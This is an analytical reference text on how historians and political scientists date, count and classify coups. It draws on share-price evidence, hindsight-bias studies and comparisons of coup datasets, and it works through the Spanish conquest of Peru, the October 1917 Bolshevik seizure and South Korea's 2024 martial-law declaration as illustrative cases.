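Stock prices offer numerical estimates from people who had money at stake and didn't yet know the outcome. Dube and colleagues studied covert operations against the governments of Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile between 1952 and 1973. Each government had taken property from publicly traded companies, which stood to get it back if the government fell. The economists used declassified documents to identify 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. They then measured how the companies' share prices moved afterwards, adjusting for the wider market and for how much each company had lost.

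The shares of a company that had lost everything would have risen by an estimated 9.4% over the four days beginning with an approval. Real companies had lost much less, so their shares typically rose by under 2%. The estimate was 13.4% for operations that the planners later cancelled, which suggests that traders were reacting to leaked decisions and not to the coups themselves. There was no effect for Cuba, perhaps because traders already expected an invasion or thought it would fail. The effect disappeared when the economists moved the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction. In the four successful coups, the secret decisions produced about three quarters of the total share price gain.

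The study doesn't convert prices into chances of success, but its figures for Iran allow a rough estimate. If traders gave the coup no chance before the first approval, were certain of success by the end, and always placed the same value on success, then each share of the total gain equals a rise in the chance of success. The result depends on whether the coup's own effect is measured on the first day of the new government or over 15 to 20 August 1953.

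| Event in 1953 | Rise, using the first day of the new government | Rise, using the whole coup |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and MI6 approve the coup, 19 June | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Churchill approves it, 1 July | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Eisenhower approves it, 11 July | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| The coup itself | 0.18 | 0.37 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the first method counts all three approvals as decisive but not the coup, while the second counts the coup and two of the approvals. The differences between the approvals mean little, because Dube and colleagues estimated one average effect for all the approvals in Iran. The effects of the later approvals look larger only because the percentage gains compound.

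Share prices also combine the chance that a coup will succeed with the value of its success to the company. In Guatemala, United Fruit's shares seem to have fallen over the course of the coup, although the estimate is imprecise, and they rose on the first day of the new government. The estimates are a fall of 10% and a rise of 23% for a company that had lost everything. United Fruit had lost property worth only about 15% of its market value, so its own shares moved much less. The shares fell while the coup was succeeding, which the economists attribute to the junta that took over when Árbenz resigned, because it didn't support giving the company its property back. Most seizures of power also have no listed company whose fortunes depend so directly on the result.

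### Hindsight and failed attempts

Coders could estimate the probabilities themselves from historical accounts, but they would usually know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff tested how much this knowledge changes estimates. Students read a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those told that the British had won, and asked how likely this had been given the passage, gave an average of 57.2%. Across several stories, being told that an outcome had happened, whether or not it really had, raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

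A shift of this size could change a count. If the chance never falls and the threshold is 0.20, a starting chance of 34% allows at most three decisive moves, while 57% allows at most two.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among students who believed that the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Coders who know that a coup succeeded might similarly look for moves that explain the success and pass over mistakes that would have seemed just as important if it had failed.

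The size of the effect is uncertain. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports that more than 800 papers have discussed the bias, but attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people tried to ignore the outcome they had been told, have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. One failure, by Seda and colleagues in another paper titled *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference in its main comparison among 431 participants in Brazil, though an exploratory analysis found a small effect. The reports of the two failures describe their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent.

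Failed attempts also pose a problem, because no move in them led to success. The but-for and sufficient-set tests can identify what caused the failure, but that is often something the government did, such as the emperor's order in the Japanese case. Leaving failures out would be worse. Singh reports that about half of coups fail, and without those cases nobody could tell whether successful coups involve more decisive moves than unsuccessful ones. Capoccia and Kelemen warn of the same selection bias in studies that examine only the crises that led to change.

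The probability test can handle both kinds of case. If the colonel's first move raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.50 and a loyal general then crushes the coup, the move still added 0.40. Share prices rose after approvals of coups that never took place, which shows that such gains can leave evidence. But hindsight probably distorts estimates for failures too, because a coder who knows that the general will win may not believe the chance ever reached 0.50. Coders could instead read accounts that stop just after each move and estimate the chance before reading on. That would work better for an obscure coup than for the plot against Hitler, whose ending most coders would already know.

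## How coup datasets date and count seizures of power

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, suggest that the political scientist Claude Welch was too optimistic when he called a coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date" in 1970. They compared fourteen earlier lists of coups. In five of them, a missing day or month was the reason for more than half of the rejected entries.

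Coup datasets count whole coups, which should be easier than counting the moves within them because a coup is much more public than a colonel's order to a captain. Compilers still have to decide when a coup begins, when it has succeeded, and whether it was a coup at all. Anyone counting moves has to make similar decisions first, because they determine the period in which moves are counted.

### The first overt act

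Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt only if somebody has visibly moved to take power. The attempt must also be illegal, come from soldiers or other members of the state elite, and aim to unseat the chief executive. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because large news organisations often ignore them and partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether they would have acted.

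In an appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, Aksoy, Carter and Wright (2015) use a more exact test. The plotters must either move troops or weapons to try to oust the leader or announce publicly that the leader has fallen. At least one plotter must be a serving member of the military or security forces. The appendix also flags an attempt as a possible sham when the only evidence for it comes from the leader, and opponents accuse the leader of staging it to get rid of rivals.

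Rules like these give coders something they can look up, but they date the start of a coup late. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) note in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that virtually every coup follows a plot, which can last months or even years. Starting the count when troops leave the barracks excludes all the recruiting and planning. For Iran in 1953, it would also exclude the three secret approvals that, judging by share prices, together mattered more than the coup itself.

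Some datasets include plots. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, divide their entries into successful coups, failed attempts, discovered plots and alleged plots. They are confident they found all the successful coups, but less confident about the other classes. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, records a plot as a "conspiracy" if it was stopped before the plotters acted.

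Readers can still learn little from these entries about how successful coups were prepared, because a plot that leads to an attempt doesn't get its own entry. The data can include a conspiracy that the police broke up after two meetings, but not the two years of meetings behind a successful coup.

### Seven days or a month

In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders deposed President Mikhail Gorbachev, who returned to power three days later. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month. The Soviet attempt counts as a failure under both rules. If its leaders had held power for ten days, it would have counted as a success only under Powell and Thyne's rule.

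Powell and Thyne admit that one week is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. They see more theoretical merit in a rule from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, who counts a coup as successful if the conspirators install a government of their own choosing. But coders would need to know what the conspirators wanted, and coup leaders almost always say they want democracy and freedom. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's government in 2005 later held elections and barred members of the military from standing. They didn't install a government of their own choosing, but they may never have intended to.

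Aksoy and colleagues use a different rule, counting a coup as successful if the leader loses power during it. If the leader survives but the attempt starts a rebellion that later drives him out, they record a failed coup.

Suppose a colonel attacks the palace in March, loses, takes his regiment into the hills and captures the capital in November. The March attack counts as a failed coup, but the November victory doesn't count as a coup unless serving soldiers helped him plan it and carry it out, because the appendix excludes people who had already defected to start a rebellion. A coder who followed this rule would stop counting the colonel's moves at the retreat from the palace and miss the later ones that brought him to power.

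This rule also sets no minimum time out of office. A literal reading might count the Soviet attempt as a success, since Gorbachev lost power for three days. The coders probably didn't read it that way. In Haiti in 1989, four officers kidnapped the ruler, General Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his guards rescued him there. The appendix records this as a failure, though Avril had lost control of his movements for only a few hours.

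| Dataset | Plots that nobody acted on | Self-coups | A coup succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Excluded | Excluded | the perpetrators hold power for seven days |
| Marshall and Marshall | Included in separate classes | Listed separately, not as coups | the new executive holds effective authority for a month |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | the leader loses power during the event |
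| Cline Center | Included as conspiracies | Included | somebody seizes or removes the target's authority |

A self-coup is an unlawful extension of power by a leader already in office, such as President Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. Datasets that exclude self-coups would leave out both that case and the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in 2024.

Coders can use the success rules to label a coup's outcome, but not to date its end. Marshall and Marshall record only the day each event began, so their list can't show how long coups last.

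Even the starting date can be hard to settle. On 3 August 1968 the army of Congo-Brazzaville removed President Alphonse Massemba-Débat, then reinstated him a day later. On 5 August an officer, Marien Ngouabi, set up a rival ruling council. Fighting broke out at the end of the month, when a paramilitary force loyal to the president refused to disarm, and on 4 September Ngouabi announced that the president had resigned. Powell and Thyne recorded two coups, on 3 and 30 August, but Aksoy and colleagues recorded one, on 4 September. A coder following Powell and Thyne would count moves in two short windows, while one following Aksoy and colleagues might use a single month-long window that includes the days when the president was back in office.

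### From 2,141 entries to 457 attempts

Powell and Thyne merged the fourteen lists into one with 2,141 entries for 1950 to 2006. Many entries had no day or month, and they matched 882 of these to others with fuller dates. That left 1,259 alleged coups to check. At least two lists agreed on the exact date and outcome of 377 of them. Powell and Thyne confirmed another 73 from newspapers and other records, and rejected the remaining 809.

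| Reason for rejecting an entry | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that it happened | 171 | A few entries seem to have the wrong country or year |
| No overt attempt | 167 | The arrests in Haiti in 2000 |
| Fighting by rebels or insurgents | 153 | A guerrilla offensive in El Salvador in 1981 |
| Too vague to match with a known coup | 89 | A coup in the Dominican Republic "in 1961", when other lists have three |
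| Self-coup | 52 | A Syrian premier's attempt to extend his powers in 1962 |
| Chief executive not the target | 46 | A purge of South Vietnam's government in 1964 that left the president in place |
| Legal change of leader | 45 | The same Syrian premier's rise through a vote of confidence |
| Popular protest | 43 | Student riots in South Korea in 1960 |
| Assassination without a wider plot to take power | 25 | The killing of Rwanda's president in 1994 |
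| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 | Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 is the kind of case they exclude |

The article's text gives 139 vague entries, but its percentages imply 89, and only 89 makes the categories add up to 809.

Finally, Powell and Thyne searched the news for coups missing from all fourteen lists. They report finding seven, although they name ten. Their final count is 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. One of the new cases is Russia in 1991, presumably the attempt against Gorbachev. If so, all fourteen lists had missed one of the century's most famous coups, although three of the worldwide lists covered that year.

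The low rate of agreement, 377 out of 1,259 alleged coups, exaggerates how much the compilers disagreed. Some covered only Africa or Latin America, some stopped in the 1960s or 1970s, and some recorded only successful coups, so a coup's absence from a list doesn't always mean the compiler rejected it. Powell and Thyne stress that most of the entries they rejected fitted the original lists' definitions. They scored each list against their own decisions and found accuracy ranging from 68% to 88%.

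Researchers have arrived at different totals. Singh, for example, counted 471 coup attempts, more than Powell and Thyne found in a period ten years longer.

### Eight Syrian coups or eighteen

The sources of such differences are easier to see in a smaller comparison. Ben Hammou and colleagues compared how seven datasets recorded coups in Syria between 1949 and 1968. The seven include Colpus, which Chin, Carter and Wright published in 2021, and datasets by Bjørnskov and Rode and by Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz. Ben Hammou and colleagues also compiled their own list before looking at any of the seven.

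| Dataset | Successful | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjørnskov and Rode | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Powell and Thyne | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Marshall and Marshall | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Singh | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Cline Center | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Colpus | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Most of the gap between six successful coups and twelve must come from what the compilers counted as a successful coup, rather than from missing information. International news sources had reported all twelve, and each was in at least one of the existing datasets. In July 1963, for instance, Louay al-Atassi suddenly resigned and General Amin al-Hafiz took his place. *The New York Times* covered the change, but a coder had to decide whether such a resignation was a coup. Colpus can also include the removal of somebody who ran the country without formally being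 its chief executive.

One difficulty is deciding where one coup ends and the next begins. Ben Hammou and colleagues list a successful coup on 28 March 1962, a failed one on 31 March, and further successes on 1 and 13 April. The first two successes were four days apart, so both can satisfy a seven-day rule only if the people who took power in March, or their allies, still held it after 1 April. Another compiler could reasonably treat the whole period as one crisis and record a single coup.

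Differing definitions also lead to different classifications of other cases. Powell and Thyne count the removal of President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 as a coup. Marshall and Marshall also write that the military ousted him but list the case under resignations, apparently because Congress then followed constitutional procedure to appoint a successor. Marshall and Marshall treat the killing of Thomas Sankara, the ruler of Burkina Faso, in October 1987 as an assassination without a successful coup, whereas Aksoy and colleagues record a successful coup on the same day. Aksoy and colleagues also list a coup in Rwanda in April 1994, when the president died in an attack that Powell and Thyne exclude as an assassination.

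One project may include events that another has discarded. The Cline Center's list grew from 1,000 events in early 2024 to 1,161 by February 2026. Of the 161 additions, 66 came from re-examining events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, 47 from re-examining Colpus, and only 48 from the centre's normal annual review. A rising total in such a dataset therefore doesn't mean that coups have become more common.

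### What the newspapers missed

Sources make a much bigger difference to counts of plots. Marshall and Marshall list four plots in Syria between 1949 and 1968, and the Cline Center lists five. Ben Hammou and colleagues found nineteen by searching Arabic newspapers, memoirs, specialist histories and declassified British and American documents. The two older datasets include only Syrian plots that had appeared in *The New York Times* or *Keesing's*, a digest of world news, so they miss those that Ben Hammou and colleagues could find only in specialised sources.

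The gap was larger in countries with a reputation for stability. Ben Hammou and colleagues found fourteen coups, plots and rumours in Jordan during the same twenty years. Only four of them were in either the Cline Center's data or Marshall and Marshall's. They found eleven in Saudi Arabia, where those two datasets had none. In May 1955, the Saudi authorities discovered that officers trained in Egypt were planning to kill several members of the royal family and establish a republic. The officers were tried and executed, but the plot did not appear in the main Western sources.

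This is reporting bias, in which an event is more likely to enter the data if it interests the people who write the sources. Powell and Thyne had tested for it by checking whether the alleged coups they couldn't verify were concentrated in particular regions or decades, and found no significant pattern. Ben Hammou and colleagues, who include Powell, see a major flaw in that test. If the earlier compilers had relied on much the same newspapers, they would have missed the same coups, and those coups would never have been among the alleged coups to verify.

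The datasets also draw heavily on one another. Powell and Thyne used a list by Marshall and Marshall, who in 2011 checked their data against Powell and Thyne's and added some cases. The Cline Center used both. Colpus builds on the data of Aksoy and colleagues, who had started from Powell and Thyne's. Four datasets that agree about a coup may therefore all depend on the same newspaper report.

Local sources can also be unreliable, because an authoritarian government may prevent newspapers from reporting a real plot or force them to report an invented one. Ben Hammou and colleagues recommend comparing many kinds of source. Their results are reassuring about coups that went beyond the planning stage. In Syria, they found only one failed attempt that Western newspapers seemed to have missed.

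### Matters of judgement

That attempt, in August 1968, shows that coders can disagree even when they know about the same event. Powell and Thyne count it as a coup attempt. The Colpus researchers called it a plot, because they found reports of it in only one Lebanese newspaper, which was hostile to Syria's leaders and published them more than a week after the alleged attempt. Ben Hammou and colleagues found earlier reports in other newspapers, including one of fighting between army units in Aleppo. They think the attempt was real but can't be sure who led it. The government accused Ahmad Suwaydani, a former ally, and later imprisoned him for nearly 25 years, but several sources suggest that he had fled to Lebanon before the attempt.

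They also had trouble classifying and counting some of their own cases. They label two Syrian events "Plot/Failed" and give the number of failed attempts as six in one place and seven in another.

New evidence can change a coder's judgement. Two days after the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) gave "Maybe" as its answer to whether the attack was an attempted coup. The centre requires five things of a coup: somebody initiated it, the target has real control over national policy, the threat to the target's power is credible, the means are illegal or irregular, and the effort is organised. The first three were clear from the start, but the researchers didn't yet know whether the attackers had wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it, or how much they had planned.

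By 27 January the Cline Center had enough evidence to call the attack an attempted dissident coup, meaning one by a small group of discontented people who may come from outside the government. In December 2022 the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) added a second label, attempted auto-coup (the centre's term for a self-coup), because the researchers now had sworn testimony and other evidence that President Trump had actively tried to displace the authority of Congress. The centre's director told the Illinois News Bureau that the change reflected two years of accumulating evidence rather than any single discovery.

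The event now has both labels but still counts once. Powell and Thyne's definition would probably exclude it, because the attack was on Congress, not on the chief executive, and to the extent that Trump directed it, it was a self-coup.

In February 2024 the Cline Center reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil as a conspiracy. The release notes give no reason for the change, and they date the event to December 2022 in one passage and December 2023 in another. By the centre's definitions, this means its researchers no longer believed the plotters had acted against their target. The event stayed in the Cline Center's total, but a similar reclassification would remove it from a dataset that excludes plots.

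Changes like this can also be mistakes. When the Cline Center added the auto-coup label to the US case, it accidentally dropped the dissident label from the data, and restored it a week later. On 10 February 2026 it wrongly marked an event in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025 as a conspiracy. The centre withdrew those data files and published a correction on 17 February. Anyone who downloaded the data in between would have found that it disagreed with other lists because of a mistake rather than a different interpretation of the event.

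A more recent case was uncertain from the start. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niamey, Niger's capital, fought forces loyal to the ruling junta. Powell and Thyne tentatively added a coup attempt to their data that day and promised to record the outcome within a week. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) described a mutiny by young soldiers. Salah Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) described several hours of fighting in an apparent attempt to seize power.

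Whether a revolt counts as a mutiny or a coup attempt depends on what the soldiers wanted. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations. That was a mutiny, because the police never directly challenged the prime minister. But soldiers who lose have good reason to say they only wanted better pay or conditions, while the government has good reason to claim they wanted power.

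When the Cline Center released a revised dataset of 943 events in November 2020, it removed several variables because coders hadn't agreed on them often enough to meet the project's standard. The release notes don't name the variables or say how far short they fell. The coders disagreed even though they had a written codebook and were recording features of whole coups. Whether a move was decisive seems at least as hard to judge as most things a coup dataset might record.

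### From counting coups to counting moves

The Syrian totals differ by a factor of more than two, but counts of moves need not differ as much. Many disagreements between datasets concern borderline cases, such as a forced resignation or a plot that barely got started. Researchers counting moves can avoid most of these cases by choosing coups that every dataset includes.

Coders who agree that a coup took place may still disagree about how many moves it involved. If two coders both accept that Syria had a successful coup on 8 March 1963, one could count four moves and the other forty.

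The rules for dating a coup's start and end are more directly useful, because they suggest possible windows for counting moves. Suppose a colonel recruits six officers in the spring, one at a time. At dawn on 1 June his soldiers seize four buildings and arrest the president, and he announces on the radio that he is in charge. On 5 June his troops defeat a loyal regiment. He arrests a rival general on 20 June and wins over the commander of the navy on 25 June. Suppose also that coders agree on these facts and count each recruitment, building, arrest, broadcast, battle and new ally as one move.

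| Start of window | End of window | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| First troop movement | Radio announcement | 6 |
| First troop movement | Seven days after the announcement | 7 |
| First troop movement | One month after the announcement | 9 |
| First recruit | Radio announcement | 12 |
| First recruit | One month after the announcement | 15 |

The highest count is two and a half times the lowest, and the choice of start affects the count more than the choice of end. The end would matter more in a coup with little preparation and a long struggle afterwards. A researcher could use Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule or Marshall and Marshall's one-month rule to set the end of the window, although neither was designed for that purpose.

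The best window, like the best grain, depends on the purpose of the count. A coder needs to include the recruits to measure how much the colonel had to organise before he could act, but can start at dawn on 1 June to count the things that could go wrong once his plan was public.

A dataset's definitions can also affect whose moves count. Powell and Thyne describe a failed coup attempt in Senegal in 1962 by the prime minister, Mamadou Dia. Marshall and Marshall list a self-coup there in December 1962 by the president, Léopold Sédar Senghor, evidently in the same power struggle. A coder who started from Powell and Thyne would count Dia's moves, while one who started from Marshall and Marshall would count Senghor's, and the two might have no moves in common even if they read the same history book.

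Researchers who choose their cases from a dataset also miss the cases it leaves out. Suppose a country has had ten failed attempts of eight moves each, and police have stopped ten plots after two moves each. The average failure has five moves if the dataset includes the plots and eight if it doesn't. Reporting bias probably raises the average too. Ben Hammou and colleagues expect failed coups to be hardest to identify when they collapse quickly or never reach the capital, because the government can then deny that anything happened. Such attempts probably involved fewer moves than those that were reported.

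Choosing only coups that every dataset includes would make this worse, since the most widely recorded failures are likely to be the most dramatic. A researcher could then find that failed coups involve as many moves as successful ones only because the sample excludes short failures.

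## Three seizures of power counted by the same rule

A codebook could define a move as a choice by the side seizing power that starts with an order and ends when its result is known. Coders can apply this rule at three levels of detail. At the finest level, each order from the leaders or their deputies is one move, and orders that subordinates pass further down don't count. At the middle level, orders whose results become known together form one operation, such as the capture of a railway station. At the coarsest level, all the operations that serve one aim form one campaign.

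The rule needs two exceptions. Coders have to ignore orders that end the attempt, such as a leader calling off his troops, and fights within the side seizing power. Otherwise, both would add to the total.

The counts below are an illustration made for this reference. One coder, who knew how each case ended, made the counts and guessed the probabilities. The coder also tested whether the operations in each case were decisive, using the but-for test and the probability test with a threshold of 0.20.

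### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Pizarro left the coastal settlement of San Miguel on 24 September 1532 with 168 men. In October he sent Hernando de Soto ahead to scout. He then turned off the coast road, crossed the mountains, and entered Cajamarca on 15 November. The Inca emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother and was camped nearby with his army. Pizarro sent two parties of horsemen to invite him to Cajamarca. When Atahualpa came the next day, Pizarro's soldiers were hiding in the buildings around the main square. A friar went out to speak to the emperor, Pizarro gave the signal, and the Spaniards captured Atahualpa alive.

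A window that closes here contains one campaign, four operations (the scouting trip, the march, the invitation and the ambush) and at least nine orders. Four of the orders were for the ambush: to hide the soldiers, place the guns, send out the friar and attack.

If the outcome is Atahualpa's capture, three of the four operations pass the but-for test. The scouting trip fails, since Pizarro could have marched without it. The invitation is the least certain pass, because Atahualpa was curious about the Spaniards and might have come anyway. For the probability test, suppose the chance of capturing him was 0.05 at the start, 0.10 once the Spaniards reached Cajamarca, 0.40 once he accepted the invitation, and 1 after the ambush. Only the invitation and the ambush then pass. The march was necessary, but it raised the chance only to 0.10 because Pizarro still had fewer than 200 men against an army.

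A window that runs to 1572 gives a much longer list.

| Date | Operation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 1532 | Scouting trip, march, invitation and ambush | 4 |
| November 1532 to mid-1533 | Collection of a ransom in gold and silver | 1 |
| January to April 1533 | Expedition to the shrine of Pachacamac | 1 |
| July 1533 | Execution of Atahualpa | 1 |
| August 1533 | Coronation of a puppet emperor, Túpac Huallpa | 1 |
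| August to November 1533 | March on the Inca capital, Cuzco, and its occupation | 1 |
| December 1533 | Coronation of a second puppet, Manco Inca | 1 |
| 1534 | Conquest of Quito | 1 |
| 1536 to 1537 | Defence of Cuzco after Manco rebels | 1 |
| 1536 | Columns sent to relieve Cuzco | 4 |
| 1539 | Expedition against Manco's new state in Vilcabamba | 1 |
| 1557 to 1558 | Settlement that draws Manco's son out of Vilcabamba | 1 |
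| 1566 | Treaty with the next Inca ruler | 1 |
| 1572 | Invasion of Vilcabamba and its capture | 1 |

The total is 20 operations in five campaigns: the capture of the emperor, the occupation of Cuzco, the conquest of Quito, the war against Manco and the absorption of Vilcabamba. Nobody could list every individual order given over the forty years, but there must have been at least hundreds.

Four of the 20 operations failed completely. Kokotajlo notes that Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and each column set out on an order and had a known result. A coder who recorded only successes would count 16.

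The longer window also makes it harder to say who was seizing power. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and officials of the Spanish crown ordered the last three operations in the table. Ending the count at his death would give 17 operations. The rule excludes the civil wars that the conquerors fought in 1538, in 1542 and from 1544 to 1548. If a coder regarded the crown and the rebellious conquistadors as different sides, some battles in those wars would count as moves.

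Even 1572 is a debatable end date. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall includes the idea that the conquest was completed quickly. The Spanish executed Vilcabamba's last ruler, Túpac Amaru, in Cuzco three months after Vilcabamba fell, so the window does not include his execution.

Which operations pass the but-for test depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the success of the invasion that Pizarro began, the ambush and the defence of Cuzco both pass. If it is Spanish rule over Peru by 1572, perhaps nothing passes, because other Spaniards had forty years to try again. Pedro de Alvarado landed near Quito in 1534 with about 500 men, three times as many as Pizarro had taken to Cajamarca. His expedition is imperfect evidence that others would have tried if Pizarro had failed, since news of Pizarro's gold had helped to attract his men.

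The same two operations pass the probability test if the ambush raised the invasion's chance of lasting success from 0.10 to 0.40, and the defence of Cuzco raised it from 0.40 to 0.75 after Manco's rebellion had cut it from 0.70. On these figures, the defence passes only because the rebellion had lowered the chance so much.

Atahualpa's execution is the hardest to judge. The chroniclers disagree about whether Pizarro wanted it or gave in to newly arrived Spaniards who feared an Inca attack. Pizarro lost a hostage through whom he could give orders, but the execution made it easier to win over Atahualpa's many Inca enemies. Whether it raised or lowered the chance of success depends on which effect was larger.

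### Petrograd, October 1917

In the autumn of 1917 a Provisional Government under Alexander Kerensky ruled Russia from Petrograd, now St Petersburg. The Bolsheviks led the city's soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, and its Military Revolutionary Committee directed the seizure of power. The dates here follow the calendar Russia used at the time, thirteen days behind the modern one.

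| Date and approximate time | Operation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October, morning | Reopening of a Bolshevik printing works that the government had closed | 1 |
| Late afternoon | Central telegraph office | 1 |
| Evening | Call for sailors from Helsinki and Kronstadt | 1 |
| Evening | Government news agency | 1 |
| Evening to 8 am | Three railway stations | 3 |
| Night | Power station and post office | 2 |
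| 25 October, 3.30 am | Nikolaevsky Bridge, by the cruiser *Aurora* | 1 |
| 6 am | State Bank | 1 |
| 7 am | Telephone exchange | 1 |
| 10 am | Proclamation that the government has fallen | 1 |
| Midday | Dispersal of the Pre-Parliament, an advisory assembly | 1 |
| Evening to 2 am on 26 October | Siege of the Winter Palace and arrest of the ministers | 1 |

These two days contain 15 operations but at least 18 orders, because the siege alone involved at least four: to surround the palace, deliver an ultimatum, fire a blank from the *Aurora* and shell the building from a fortress across the river. The true number of orders is certainly higher.

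Some important events don't count as moves because no one ordered them. On 24 October the government sent military cadets to hold the Liteiny Bridge, and a crowd disarmed them without waiting for the committee to order it. The bridge changed hands in the Bolsheviks' favour.

Historians disagree about whether these operations belonged to one campaign or two. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*, Alexander Rabinowitch (1976) argues that the committee was mostly defending the soviet until the night of 24 October, when it went on the offensive under pressure from Lenin. On that reading there were two campaigns. In *The Russian Revolution*, Richard Pipes (1990) describes a planned coup that the Bolsheviks presented as self-defence, which would make the operations a single campaign.

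If the outcome is the arrest of the ministers, the siege is the only operation that passes the but-for test. The committee could have arrested them without taking any particular railway station, and probably without taking the bank or the news agency. Even the siege passes only if we ignore the possibility of another attempt the next day.

None of the operations passes the probability test if Leon Trotsky, who led the soviet, was right that the insurrection was at least three-quarters settled before it began. He made this claim in *Lessons of October* (1924), noting that the soviet had by then opposed the transfer of the city's garrison to the front, set up the committee and appointed its own commissars in the army. From a starting chance of 0.75, at most one of the 15 operations could have added 0.20, and only if the other 14 together added no more than 0.05. Trotsky was writing as one of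 the winners, seven years later, so hindsight may have inflated his estimate. But even if the starting chance was 0.40, each capture could easily have added only 0.03 or 0.05, and none would have reached the threshold. If a coder merged the captures into one operation, that operation would probably pass.

The struggle for the garrison doesn't appear in the table because it came before the window. On 21 and 22 October the committee demanded control over the garrison's orders. When the district commander refused, the committee told the soldiers to obey only orders it had signed. If this gave the Bolsheviks most of their advantage, as Trotsky thought, a window limited to fighting and arrests leaves out the most decisive moves.

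Ending the window on 6 January 1918, when the Bolsheviks dissolved the elected Constituent Assembly, adds nine operations:

- formation of an all-Bolshevik government (26 October)
- a decree against hostile newspapers (27 October)
- the defeat of Kerensky's Cossacks at Pulkovo, outside the city (30 October)
- suppression of a revolt by military cadets (29 October)
- a ban on the liberal Kadet party (28 November)
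- creation of the Cheka, a political police force (7 December)
- a coalition with the Left Socialist Revolutionaries (December)
- the dispersal by gunfire of a march in support of the Assembly (5 January)
- closure of the Assembly after a single sitting (6 January)

This makes 24 operations. It adds two campaigns, one to defeat the counterattack and one to remove political rivals, bringing the total to three or four.

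If the outcome is now defined as the Bolsheviks still governing in January, the battle at Pulkovo and the closure of the Assembly arguably pass the but-for test. The Socialist Revolutionaries had won far more seats than the Bolsheviks and could have used the Assembly to form a different government. But they might not have been able to enforce its decisions, because the Bolsheviks had most of the soldiers in the city.

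If Pulkovo raised the Bolsheviks' chance of survival from 0.45 to 0.70, and closing the Assembly raised it from 0.85 to 0.95, only Pulkovo passes the probability test. By January most people expected the Bolsheviks to close the Assembly if it opposed them, so the order to close it changed little.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority of its 300 members. Police and soldiers tried to seal off the building, but lawmakers climbed the fences, gathered in the main chamber and voted 190 to 0 against martial law at about 1 am. Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

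Most of the times in the next table come from Hong, Ju and colleagues (2024), *South Korea's Political Turmoil*, a timeline by the Korea Economic Institute of America. Most of the orders come from the Constitutional Court's April 2025 ruling that removed Yoon, as translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The order about media outlets comes from JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*, a report on the former interior minister's conviction for passing it on.

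| Time | Operation | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| About 10.25 pm | Televised declaration of martial law | 1 |
| 10.41 pm | Summons to military commanders and a higher state of alert | 2 |
| From about 11 pm | Police blockade of the Assembly | 1 to 7 |
| 11.25 pm | Ban on political activity, with controls on the media | 1 to 5 |
| From 12.07 am | Entry of troops into the Assembly | 1 |
| Before the vote | Attempt to drag lawmakers out | At least 2 |
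| During the night | Search for politicians and former judges to arrest | 2 |
| During the night | Raid on the election commission | 1 |
| During the night | Attempt to cut off power and water to critical media outlets | 1 |

The night included nine operations and between 12 and 22 orders. Most of the uncertainty comes from the blockade. Yoon telephoned the national police chief six times and had the martial law commander tell the chief what the ban contained. A coder could count these seven communications as one repeated order or as seven orders. The ban had five provisions, so it could count as one order or five.

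The window may also split the blockade. Hong and colleagues report that, according to investigators, Yoon met two police chiefs at a safe house three hours before the declaration. If he gave them their instructions there, the blockade began during the preparations and ended during martial law.

Courts have since established that three preparatory operations took place. In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. According to Financial News' *Supreme Court Upholds Roh Sang-won's Two-Year Prison Sentence* (2026), he had obtained data on agents to form a unit that would investigate alleged election fraud under martial law.

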